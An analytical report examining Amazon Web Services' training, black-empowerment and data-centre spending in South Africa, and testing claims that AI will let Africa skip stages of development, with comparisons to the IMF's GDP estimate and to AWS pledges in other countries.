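- AWS says re/Start puts more than 90% of its graduates worldwide in touch with employers for interviews, which is a long way short of a job.
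- AWS sponsored over 100 unemployed young people in technical posts through the Youth Employment Service, a business-led scheme. At least 80% moved into permanent technical jobs, according to AWS (2024).

The last result is impressive in a country with so much youth unemployment. But these young people had paid positions at a technology company, and most of the 350,000 did not get one from their training, so their success is weak evidence of what a short online course achieves.

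Creamer Media (2026) reported in February that AWS was placing 20 unemployed IT graduates in Home Affairs offices in Gauteng, with pay, mentoring and cloud training until December. AWS has also partnered with the government's higher education department to teach basic cloud and AI skills at West Coast TVET College, a vocational college, according to Bizcommunity's *DHET, AWS partner to bring cloud and AI skills to Tvet students*.

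The training also benefits AWS, because people who learn on its software tend to recommend it to their employers. Much of what they learn, such as how networks and databases work, would still help them at a company that uses Microsoft or Google.

### Funding black-owned firms instead of selling shares

South Africa scores companies under its broad-based black economic empowerment (B-BBEE) rules, which are meant to undo the economic exclusion of black people under apartheid. The score depends partly on how much of a company black South Africans own. A good score helps a company win government contracts and attracts private customers, who improve their own scores by buying from well-scored suppliers.

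This is awkward for multinationals that own all their foreign subsidiaries outright. The rules let them pay for approved development programmes instead of selling shares, an arrangement known as an equity equivalent. The law firm CMS explains that this option is open only to companies that allow no local ownership anywhere outside their home country. If a company has sold shares in its Brazilian business to Brazilians, for example, it has to offer shares in its South African business too.

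In return, the company can receive up to 25 points for ownership, according to *Equity Equivalent Investment Programme (EEIP)*, a 2022 presentation to Parliament by the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition. Under the general rule in Acts Online's *Statement 103*, the company contributes either 25% of the value of its South African operations or 4% of its yearly revenue there. The technology sector's version instead uses 30% of the value or a share of profits, according to Acts Online.

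The department approved Amazon's programme in 2019. AWS promised R365 million over seven years, through December 2026, to develop small, entirely black-owned technology companies. This was a middling sum for a multinational. In the department's list, IBM had promised R700 million and J.P. Morgan R340 million.

If the department set the R365 million at 25% of the value of Amazon's South African operations, it must have valued them at about R1.5 billion in 2019, before the Cape Town region opened. By the end of 2022, AWS had spent more than ten times that amount on the region. Spending is not the same as the value of a business, and AWS has not said which formula applied, but a new programme based on the current size of its business would probably cost much more.

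### What the 47 firms received

AWS set out to develop 47 firms, each over 18 to 24 months. The firms get operating funds, technical training, business coaching and help finding customers, and AWS takes no shares in them, according to Engineering News' *Amazon Web Services unveils fourth round of funding for black entrepreneurs*. If AWS spends the full R365 million, that is about R7.8 million a firm, including the cost of running the programme.

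ITWeb's sponsored article *How AWS is helping to build SA's next generation of cloud entrepreneurs* reported in August 2026 that the programme had supported 47 companies, so AWS has reached its target for the number of firms it takes on. It is less clear how many have finished. Gibson reported in March 2024 that AWS had successfully developed 27, but in November of that year AWS counted only 21 graduates. The other six may still have been in the programme or have dropped out. Applications for the last group closed in December 2024, so some of its members may not finish until early 2027.

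The graduates did well by AWS's own measures. Ten of the 21 had reached the Advanced level in its partner network, and the other 11 were one level below, at Select. Employees at firms in the programme held nearly 500 AWS certificates. ITWeb Africa quoted Chris Erasmus, the AWS country manager, as saying in May 2024 that the firms' revenues had grown by 126% on average. One or two very small firms that grew tenfold could account for much of that average, and AWS did not compare the firms with similar ones outside the programme.

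The firms had created 33 jobs by February 2022, and AWS had hired three more people itself. By April 2023 AWS put the number of permanent jobs at 75, of which 24 went to women and 17 to young people. It does not seem to have published a newer total, although the programme has taken on many more firms since. AWS also has not published how many of its 47 firms are still trading. That number would be a useful test of the programme, because AWS cites research showing that most small South African businesses fail within a few years.

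AWS also benefits commercially, because the firms it trains sell, install and maintain its services, and each new customer they find is also a customer for AWS. AWS therefore has a reason to help them succeed, but they also come to depend on one supplier's prices and technology. A fund that gave each firm R7.8 million to spend as it liked would make the firms less dependent, though they might have fewer customers.

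The harder objection is that the equity equivalent programme gives black South Africans no ownership of AWS, though they own all of 47 small firms under it. A share sale would give them part of AWS's business in the country and part of its profits for as long as they kept the shares. Parks Tau, the minister responsible for the rules, told a conference in November 2026 that empowerment must now be about "ownership that earns real control", according to SAnews' *B-BBEE must be about ownership that earns real control* (2026).

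Even so, the government does not seem to want to abolish equity equivalents. In January 2026 Tau published a draft revision, DTIC's *Statement 103* (2026), that keeps the targets of 25% of value or 4% of revenue. It would let companies pay into a Transformation Fund or make partial contributions for fewer points, and it would cap administrative spending at 15%. To keep its points after a programme ends, a company would have to pay for a new programme. AWS's programme ends this month, and the sponsored article in August did not mention a successor.

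## Can Africa skip stages of development with AI?

Jyoti Ball's argument that AI will let Africans skip stages of development, as mobile phones did, is partly right. AI can stand in for specialists who are scarce in much of Africa, such as crop advisers and tutors. But it also needs electricity, internet access and skills that many Africans lack, and mobile phones needed much less of all three.

### Ball's argument

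As the press reported it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Africans got mobile phones without waiting for copper telephone lines.
2. They got mobile money, which lets people store and send money by phone, without waiting for bank branches.
3. Cloud computing and AI remove a similar barrier, because a company can rent technology that it could not afford to build.
4. African companies can therefore overtake established ones.

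Ball left the third step mostly unstated. Ball said that in earlier waves of technology, the organisations furthest ahead had the biggest advantage, but that with AI, newcomers are passing them.

The first two steps are broadly true, though some details are shaky. According to Gibson, Ball said that South Africa had 4 million phone connections for 40 million people in 1990 and now has more than two per person. Malinga reported "more than 100 million" mobile connections. South Africa has about 63 million people, so 100 million connections would be only 1.6 per person, and two per person would take about 126 million. The total also doesn't show how many people have phones, because someone with two SIM cards counts twice.

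Ball also said that Africa built the world's first mobile money system, but phone companies in the Philippines offered one several years before Kenya's M-Pesa opened in 2007. Africa does lead in using mobile money. It had about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered accounts at the end of 2024, according to *Unlocking the Potential*, a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026).

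The history of phones does not fully support the fourth step. Africans who skipped copper lines got the same mobile phones as Europeans, so they caught up but did not overtake them. Likewise, an established insurer can rent the same AI models as a start-up, so access to AI alone gives the start-up no advantage. The start-up may still win if the insurer is slow or stuck with old software.

### Why mobile money spread

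A worker in Nairobi can send money home with M-Pesa by giving cash to a shopkeeper who acts as an agent. The shopkeeper credits the worker's phone account, the worker sends the money by phone, and a relative in a village collects cash from another agent. M-Pesa works on the cheapest phones, without an internet connection. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty, roughly 2% of all households in Kenya.

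Other countries had less success than Kenya, where most phone users were already Safaricom customers and the central bank let the company start M-Pesa without a banking licence. For years, Nigeria's central bank did not let phone companies run such services themselves. In South Africa, Vodacom closed M-Pesa in 2016 because too few people used it. The country had skipped copper phone lines, but many South Africans already had bank accounts and could use cash machines, so M-Pesa solved a smaller problem for them.

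People skip a stage most readily when the older system is missing and the new one can do its job. A phone mast replaces hundreds of copper lines, and a shopkeeper with a phone replaces a bank branch. But Schindler and colleagues note that electricity has spread slowly in sub-Saharan Africa, while mobile phones and the internet have spread rapidly.

### What AI needs, and what it can replace

Whitehead ended the headline of the September article on Ball's speech with the objection "The Analogy Has a Gap". The most serious gap is that a phone mast replaced the missing infrastructure, whereas AI needs electricity and internet connections. A place without them has to get them first.

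About half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable power, according to Schindler and colleagues. A phone needs only an occasional charge at a solar kiosk, but a company that relies on AI needs power for its computers and network throughout the working day. In the region, 78% of companies report regular power cuts, and the average loss is 8.4% of annual sales, compared with 5.2% worldwide. Cloud computing solves part of this problem because the servers can be somewhere with better power. A Kenyan company can use servers in Cape Town that have back-up generators, but it still needs power for its own office.

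Internet access is the next obstacle. Mobile networks cover 86% of the region's population, but only 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 68% of people worldwide. Smartphones made up about 55% of the region's mobile connections in 2023. Many people who could use mobile money therefore cannot yet use an ordinary AI app.

Some AI services get around this by using text messages. Schindler and colleagues cite a farming advice service whose users had 16.6% higher crop yields and 23% higher farm incomes in a single season than a matched group of farmers. The farmers were not assigned at random, so the users may already have been more motivated. Another service, Darli AI, works in 27 languages, 20 of them African. Farmers can use such tools without a smartphone, much as they use M-Pesa.

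Skills are harder to compare. Anyone who can write a message can ask a chatbot a question, which takes little more training than M-Pesa did. But a company that wants AI to process insurance claims needs people who can connect it to customer records, test it and keep the data secure. AWS evidently sees this as a problem, since it has a $1 billion business that sends its engineers to customers. Jonathan Allen, an AWS executive, told the Johannesburg summit that the business is for organisations that have finished experimenting and want AI in their main operations, Malinga reported.

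Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI use in sub-Saharan Africa is still below 10%, a third to a half of the rate in Europe and the Americas. The figure comes from Microsoft's data on Windows computers, with an adjustment for phones, so it could miss people who get AI advice by text message. But they are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

AI can, however, replace some of the expertise that Africa lacks. The IMF team cites a six-week programme of chatbot tutoring in Nigerian secondary schools, where pupils learned about as much as they normally would in two years. In a Kenyan study of nearly 40,000 patient visits, those with AI support had 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These results are better evidence for Ball's argument than the growth of phone connections, because training enough teachers and doctors takes many years. The schools and clinics still needed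 power and a connection.

### Who owns the technology and who earns from it

Ball wants Africans to be "building AI and owning AI", not only using it. Africans did not fully own the earlier technologies either. Vodafone, a British company that owned part of Safaricom, developed M-Pesa with British aid money. African networks bought most of their equipment from Europe and China. Kenyans still benefited from cheap payments, so foreign ownership does not by itself invalidate the comparison.

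The difference is how much of the business was local. The masts were in Kenya, the government could license and tax the company that ran them, and thousands of shopkeepers earned commissions as agents. A company that uses Claude through Cape Town pays AWS for a model that almost certainly runs abroad. The service doesn't need anyone in the company's town to own a mast or hand out cash, so less of the money stays there. Schindler and colleagues warn that countries with weak infrastructure may come to depend on foreign services and have little bargaining power over data and prices.

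The best reply is that AI costs little compared with the value of what a company can build on it. Suppose a lender in Lagos earns $10 from a loan and pays 20 cents, or 2% of that revenue, for the AI that checked the application. The lender owns its customer list and software, and can switch suppliers if the price rises. It could also download an open model for free and run it on a rented server, whereas phone companies never gave away their networks in this way. The IMF team notes that open models from China's DeepSeek are already popular with African developers.

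This reply works for companies that use AI, but less well for those that want to develop their own models. Only 5% of African AI specialists have reliable access to the powerful computers that research needs, according to a United Nations figure cited by the IMF team. Someone in a rich country can test a change to a model every 30 minutes, while someone in Africa may wait up to six days for a result. Renting computers should help, but the newest AI chips do not seem to be available in Cape Town, so developers would have to rent them overseas.

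### The $16.5 billion forecast

Ball cited Mastercard for a forecast that Africa's AI market would grow by 27% a year to reach $16.5 billion by 2030. *AI in Africa to top $16.5B by 2030* (2025), Mastercard's announcement of its white paper, credits the forecast to the data company Statista and gives a starting value of $4.5 billion in 2025.

*Africa's AI Economy Projected to Surpass $16.5 Billion by 2030* (Mdlokovana, 2025) gives an annual growth rate of 27.42%, but growing from $4.5 billion to $16.5 billion in five years takes about 30% a year. At 27.42%, the market would have to start at $4.9 billion to reach $16.5 billion. Perhaps someone combined numbers from two editions of the forecast. The error is small and matters less than the disagreement over the market's current size.

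Grand View Research, another market-research company, valued the South African market at about $3.4 billion in 2025 and expected it to exceed $40 billion by 2033, according to the International Trade Administration's *Artificial Intelligence South Africa*. The 2025 figure is three quarters of Statista's total for Africa. Mastercard also mentions a projected $1.4 billion for Nigeria in 2025, which would put the two countries together above the total for the whole continent. At Grand View's growth rate, South Africa would reach about $16 billion in 2030, nearly all of what Statista expects for Africa. The companies must be counting different things as AI.

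Even a correct market forecast would be weak evidence about whether Africa can skip stages of development. It estimates customers' spending on AI, some of which will go to foreign suppliers such as AWS. A large market benefits AWS, but African companies gain only if AI is worth more to them than they pay for it.

### What the IMF's 4% means

Ball also forecast that AI could add four percentage points to Africa's GDP if the continent lays the right foundations. Malinga correctly credited this forecast to the IMF, while Gibson wrongly credited it to the World Economic Forum. The 4% figure and the phrase "right foundations" both appear in an article by three IMF economists, which the news agency IPS republished as *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026).

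The figure is a one-off increase in the level of GDP, built up over ten years, which adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. It covers sub-Saharan Africa, which excludes Egypt and Morocco. The World Bank expects the region to grow by 4.3% in 2026, according to Polity's *World Bank raises Africa's 2026 growth forecast, urges AI investments* (2026). At that rate the economy would be 52% larger after ten years, and the extra 4% from AI would make it 58% larger. Someone who misread "four percentage points" as an increase in annual growth would expect it to be 122% larger.

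The IMF team also gives a much lower estimate for a region that stays as it is. For both estimates, the economists take each industry and multiply the share of its work that AI can affect, the share of companies or workers that use AI, and the saving on each task. If AI can help with 20% of an industry's work, 10% of companies use it and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%, productivity rises by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6%. Tripling the share of companies that use AI would triple the gain. The team then weights each industry's gain by its sales relative to GDP and adds up the results.

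Higher productivity also makes investment more attractive. To allow for this, the team divides the productivity gain by 1 − s, where s is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. Because s is about a half, the GDP gain is about twice the productivity gain. Under current conditions, productivity rises by 0.2% over ten years and GDP by 0.4%. The article that IPS republished gives 0.2% for GDP, which seems to be the productivity figure.

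The 4% is made up as follows:

| Source of the gain over ten years | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Productivity under current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI becomes useful in more industries | 0.3 |
| Companies and workers adopt it faster | 0.8 |
| Farming becomes more productive | 0.8 |
| Extra investment | 1.9 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Almost half of the total therefore comes from the assumption that investment will rise in step with productivity. This seems optimistic for a region where investors are scarce. Venture capital funding in Africa fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024, and 84% of it went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In separate work, the team estimated that knock-on effects in the rest of the economy, such as workers changing industries, would subtract about 0.1 percentage points a year. Over ten years, this could remove a quarter of the 4%, although the team calls the effect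 limited.

The estimate could also be too low. It assumes that AI saves about 30% on a task, while some newer studies have found gains of almost 60% for programmers. The ratings of which jobs AI can affect build on work from 2021 and 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. Economists using similar methods for the United States have estimated productivity gains from 0.7% to 6% over ten years.

The 4% scenario requires better electricity, internet access, skills and regulation. Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) reported that the benefit could be negligible without such reforms. AWS's data centres in Cape Town help with access to computing, and its courses help somewhat with skills, but neither supplies electricity to villages without it. If conditions stay as they are, the IMF team expects productivity gains of about 1% in Europe and the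 Americas, five times the gain in sub-Saharan Africa. AI would then leave Africa further behind, the opposite of what Ball predicted.

### The three companies

Aerobotics, the tree-monitoring company, is Ball's best example of Africans building AI. According to Malinga, it uses SageMaker, an AWS service for building and running AI models. Aerobotics sells its product in the United States and elsewhere, so foreign customers pay a South African company, which pays part of that money to AWS for computing.

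The figures of 65 million trees and 18 countries come from Ball. Schindler and colleagues credit Aerobotics with 15% higher yields and 15% less pesticide, but they cite another publication for this and do not describe a comparison with similar farms. Aerobotics was an AWS customer before the Cape Town region opened, so its success shows that an African company can compete abroad using rented computers, but not that those computers have to be in Africa. The company's head office is in Cape Town, but that does not show who owns its shares.

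The East African insurer supports the argument less well. Launching a new product in 20 days is quick for an insurer, but Ball did not say how long the work would have taken without AI, what the product was or whether anyone bought it. The insurer may also be an established company using AI to keep its lead. Any competitor with an AWS account could use the same tools. The insurer presumably owns the product but relied on Amazon's technology to make it.

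The unnamed financial company that serves informal shops is the closest parallel to mobile money. An identity check costs much the same for a small account as for a large one. To use invented figures, if a manual check costs R60 and a small shop brings in R40 a year, the company loses R20 on the shop in the first year. If AI cuts the cost of the check to R5, the company makes R35. A real saving of this kind would bring in customers whom banks have ignored.

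Ball did not give the cost of a check or the number of new customers. The error rate matters too, because a shopkeeper whom the software wrongly rejects may have no other way to get an account. If the company uses a model that runs abroad, it also has to send customers' identity details out of the country. M-Pesa's agents never had to do this when they checked identity cards in person.

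## How the sum compares with other data-centre spending

The 2023 pledge averages $214 million a year, based on AWS's dollar figure. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on property and equipment worldwide in 2026, so the yearly average for Cape Town is about 0.1% of that. The pledge looks fairly ordinary next to AWS's plans for Thailand and Chile, whose economies are roughly the size of South Africa's, but it is small for a whole continent.

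### Amazon's worldwide spending

Amazon bought $131.8 billion of property and equipment in 2025. It received $3.5 billion from equipment sales and incentives, so its net spending was $128.3 billion. In February 2026 the company planned to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

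That is about $600 million a day. At this rate, Amazon spends as much as Cape Town's yearly average in eight and a half hours, and as much as the whole $1.5 billion pledge in two and a half days.

Amazon may spend more than $220 billion in 2026. In the 12 months to September, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, which was $42.4 billion less than it spent on property and equipment, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). That implies spending of about $210.7 billion, of which some $172 billion fell in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). It would have to cut that to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter to end the year at $220 billion, although it expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

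The 0.1% figure is inexact because AWS's pledge includes wages, electricity and other running costs, which capital spending excludes. If running costs made up 40% of the pledge, a share assumed purely for illustration, the rest would average about $128 million a year, or 0.06% of Amazon's total. Excluding the robots and satellites that the $220 billion also pays for would raise the share, although most of that money is for AWS. Converting the pledge at the stronger rand of August 2026 would raise it to 0.12%. With any of these adjustments, Cape Town still gets a tiny part of Amazon's capital spending.

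Adding running costs to Amazon's side would not solve the problem. AWS's operating expenses of $83.1 billion in 2025 include depreciation, which spreads the cost of earlier purchases over their years of use, so adding these expenses to capital spending would count many servers twice.

The average yearly spending planned for Cape Town has also shrunk as a share of Amazon's net capital spending, from 0.28% in 2024, when that spending was $77.7 billion, to 0.17% in 2025. Amazon's spending has nearly tripled in two years, while the published plan for Cape Town is still the one from 2023.

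### AWS's plans for other countries

Amazon has increased its planned spending in several other countries. In 2021, AWS planned to spend €2.5 billion in Spain over ten years. Amazon now puts its investment there at €33.7 billion, more than 13 times as much, though the two figures may cover different periods and businesses.

In June 2026 Amazon added $13 billion to its plans for India, bringing the total to $48 billion for 2026 to 2030. Much of this is for warehouses and deliveries. Over $21 billion is for AI and cloud, according to Reuters' *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI* (2026). That averages over $4.2 billion a year, about 20 times the figure for Cape Town. The added money will expand the data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad, where customers will be able to use Amazon's own AI chips.

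AWS promised in March 2024 to invest more than $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia (PPC Land, 2026). It gave no end date, so there is no yearly average to compare. The money is for a cloud region that AWS still expected to open in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). AWS's Middle East manager, Madhavi Reddy, has since described the $5.3 billion as part of more than $10.3 billion of capital investment in the country, according to الاقتصادية's *أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية* (2026).

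AWS is also working with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, on a site for AI chips in Riyadh, where they plan to offer up to 50 megawatts (MW) by 2028. A common rule of thumb is that AI data centres cost about $40 billion per gigawatt, chips included. At that rate, 50 MW would cost around $2 billion, and the entire African pledge of $1.5 billion would buy less than 40 MW.

Announcements outside Africa need the same caution as the one in Johannesburg. In November 2025 AWS and Humain announced up to 150,000 AI accelerators for the Riyadh site. If the site has 50 MW, each accelerator would get about 330 watts, far less than NVIDIA's newest chips need. The site will therefore either grow well beyond 50 MW or hold many fewer chips.

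Thailand and Chile are better comparisons for South Africa than India is, because AWS planned a single region in each and their economies are roughly the size of South Africa's. AWS planned to spend more than $5 billion in Thailand over 15 years, according to Amazon's *AWS to Launch an Infrastructure Region in Thailand* (2022). The region opened in January 2025, and Amazon's *AWS Launches Infrastructure Region in Thailand* still gave the same sum. In Chile, AWS plans to spend $4 billion over 15 years, with three data centres in the province of Santiago, according to the government agency InvestChile (2025).

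These plans average $333 million a year for Thailand and $267 million for Chile, both more than South Africa's $214 million. AWS won't need 15 years to build three data centres, so both totals almost certainly include running costs, as South Africa's does.

The gap narrows further when measured as a share of GDP. AWS's yearly average is roughly 0.06% of GDP in both South Africa and Thailand, 0.08% in Chile and 0.11% in India. AWS also opened its Cape Town region three years before the pledge period began, so some of the initial building costs fall in the earlier R15.6 billion, while the Thai and Chilean totals include all such costs.

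### Microsoft, Google and Cassava in Africa

Microsoft opened cloud regions in Johannesburg and Cape Town in March 2019, a year before AWS opened its own. In March 2025, Microsoft said it had spent R20.4 billion in South Africa over three years and would spend another R5.4 billion by the end of 2027. The total is R25.8 billion over about six years, or R4.3 billion a year, the same as AWS's average for 2023 to 2029.

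The figures match partly by chance, because the periods differ and Microsoft may not count running costs as AWS does. But the match suggests that AWS's spending in South Africa is not unusually large for a cloud company. AWS has only one region in the country, in Cape Town, while Microsoft has two, so some Microsoft customers can keep a distant backup without sending data abroad.

Google promised in October 2021 to invest $1 billion in Africa over five years. That averages $200 million a year, close to AWS's figure, but Google's sum included an undersea cable, loans to small businesses and investments in start-ups. Google opened a cloud region in Johannesburg in January 2024. Its pledge was for the whole continent while AWS's was for one city, so comparing the averages reveals little about which company has built more computing capacity.

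Cassava Technologies, an African company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, has a plan aimed more directly at AI. In 2025 it announced that it would install 3,000 NVIDIA accelerators in South Africa, followed by 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over three to four years. It expected to spend up to $720 million, or $48,000 per accelerator, including the equipment around it. If Cassava carries out the plan, developers could rent modern chips in five African countries, whereas the known AI chips in AWS's Cape Town region date from 2018 and 2019.

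The largest single project announced for East Africa was a $1 billion package for Kenya, which Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, presented in May 2024. It centred on a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. The first phase was to have 100 MW, and the companies spoke of eventually reaching 1 GW, equivalent to around 40% of Kenya's peak electricity demand of about 2.4 GW. They planned to open the first phase within two years of signing final agreements, so the plan set no fixed opening date.

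The companies announced the Cassava and Kenyan figures in 2024 and 2025. These figures don't show how many machines are in use, and they aren't comparable with money that AWS or Microsoft has already spent.

### The sums side by side

The table uses AWS's own dollar figures for Cape Town and an exchange rate of about R18.3 for Microsoft.

| Sum | Years | What it covers | Yearly average | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
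| AWS, Cape Town: $819 million | 2018–2022 | Building and running the region | $164 million | Spent |
| AWS, Cape Town: $1.5 billion | 2023–2029 | Building and running the region | $214 million | Under way; amount spent unpublished |
| Amazon, worldwide: $128.3 billion | 2025 | Property and equipment for all its businesses | $128.3 billion | Spent |
| Amazon, worldwide: $220 billion | 2026 | Property and equipment for all its businesses | $220 billion | About $172 billion spent by September |
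| Amazon, India: over $21 billion | 2026–2030 | AI and cloud | $4.2 billion | Under way |
| AWS, Saudi Arabia: over $5.3 billion | No end date | Cloud region | Unknown | Region due in December 2026 |
| AWS, Thailand: over $5 billion | 15 years | Cloud region | $333 million | Under way; region open |
| AWS, Chile: $4 billion | 15 years | Cloud region | $267 million | Announced in 2025; region not yet open |
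| Microsoft, South Africa: $1.1 billion | About 2022–2024 | Data centres | $370 million | Spent |
| Microsoft, South Africa: $0.3 billion | 2025–2027 | Cloud and AI infrastructure | $100 million | Promised in 2025 |
| Google, Africa: $1 billion | 2021–2026 | Cable, loans, start-ups and other projects | $200 million | Promised in 2021 |
| Cassava, five countries: up to $720 million | About four years | AI data centres | $180 million | Promised in 2025 |
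| Microsoft and G42, Kenya: $1 billion | No end date | Data centre and related projects | Unknown | Promised in 2024 |

### Africa's share of the world's data centres

Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to estimates from 2024, but about 18% of the world's people and under 3% of its output. Companies buy computing according to their income more than their headcount, so low incomes explain much of the gap between Africa's share of capacity and its share of population. They don't explain all of it, because the continent would have about three times its current capacity if its share of capacity matched its share of output.

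Power accounts for some of the rest. Coping with power cuts adds to the cost. One large AI site can also use a substantial part of a small country's electricity, as the Kenyan plan illustrates, so the site's owner may have to pay for new power stations too.

Borrowing costs are another obstacle. Suppose a company borrows $100 million for ten years to build a data centre. At 6% interest it repays $13.6 million a year, and at 14% it repays $19.2 million, or 41% more. At the higher rate, it has to charge more for the same servers or accept lower profits. This affects local companies much more than AWS, whose parent can pay for buildings out of its worldwide income.

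AI chips are probably the scarcer resource for AWS. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon installs one about every 14 seconds and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were "gobbling it up". That rate is more than two million chips a year. At the same pace, Amazon would install 1,000 modern accelerators for Cape Town in about four hours, so it could spare them.

AWS has little commercial reason to send chips to Cape Town while customers elsewhere are waiting. It has a backlog of $578 billion in orders, according to 鲍, and it can't fill those orders with chips it sends to Cape Town. An accelerator that stands idle for half the day in Cape Town costs as much as one that works around the clock in Virginia. African customers would have to show they could keep the chips busy, which is hard to do before the chips arrive.

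### Two sums that are not part of the pledge

AWS announced two other amounts in 2026, but neither is for African data centres. Adding them to the $1.5 billion would give a misleading total of $2.6 billion.

The larger sum is the $1 billion for the unit that Amazon launched worldwide to place AWS engineers with customers. It covers engineering teams, marketing funds, cash and credits for customers, and payments to partner companies, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). African companies can hire the engineers, and Malinga reported that AWS plans to employ thousands of them. AWS did not promise a specific amount for Africa when it presented the unit in Johannesburg.

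The other sum is the $100 million for health organisations. It is also worldwide and runs for five years, an average of $20 million a year (Hughes, 2026, *AWS pledges $100M in cloud, AI credits to close health equity gaps*). Each organisation gets credits based on its estimated needs and has up to two years to use them.

Credits also cost AWS less than their face value. In 2025 AWS's operating expenses were 65 cents for every dollar of sales. At that rate, services priced at $100 million would cost it about $65 million to provide, and less if the organisations used servers that would otherwise be idle.

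Adding the credits to the 2023 pledge could also count some spending twice. If a Kenyan clinic spends its credits on servers in Cape Town, AWS has already counted the cost of running those servers, including electricity and wages, in that pledge.

### Is the pledge large for its market?

Whether the pledge is large enough depends on whether it is meant for South Africa or the whole continent. For South Africa, there is a good case that it is. The pledge is similar to AWS's plan for Thailand as a share of GDP, and similar to Microsoft's spending in rand terms. AWS's average of R4.3 billion a year is also more than the R3.1 billion that all spending on cloud services added to the South African economy in 2021, according to consultants' estimates.

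AWS can also build in stages. If its servers fill up, it can install more within months, and the pledge doesn't cap its spending at R30.4 billion. If it built too much, idle machines would raise its costs in a region that is already about 20% more expensive than its cheapest region. A cautious investment may therefore suit customers who mostly need ordinary servers and databases.

The pledge looks much smaller if the market is all of Africa, as AWS and the press have described it. Cape Town is AWS's only region on a continent of about 1.5 billion people, so $214 million a year is 14 cents a person. Amazon's plan for AI and cloud in India comes to almost $3 a person a year. Differences in income can't explain the gap, because India's economy is only about 1.4 times the size of Africa's and Amazon plans to spend 20 times as much there.

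Southeast Asia is another useful comparison because, like Africa, it has many countries at different levels of income. Amazon plans to have spent more than $33 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure there by 2039 (Amazon, 2026). Even if that total includes all its spending since it opened its Singapore region in 2010, the average would be $1.1 billion a year, five times the African figure. AWS has four regions in Southeast Asia, which has fewer than half as many people as Africa.

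AWS could reply that Africans have less internet access than Indians or Southeast Asians, and that African totals leave out the servers an Egyptian company rents in the closer AWS region near Milan. This is a reasonable explanation for the low spending in North Africa, but a weaker one for Nigeria and Kenya, where AWS itself planned to build Local Zones.

The amount Amazon spends in Cape Town is a poor measure of the AI that Africans can use, because machines abroad answer their requests to Claude, and Amazon pays for those machines out of the other 99.9% of its spending. Only customers who must process their data in their own country depend on the AI chips that AWS, or a rival such as Microsoft or Cassava, installs there.
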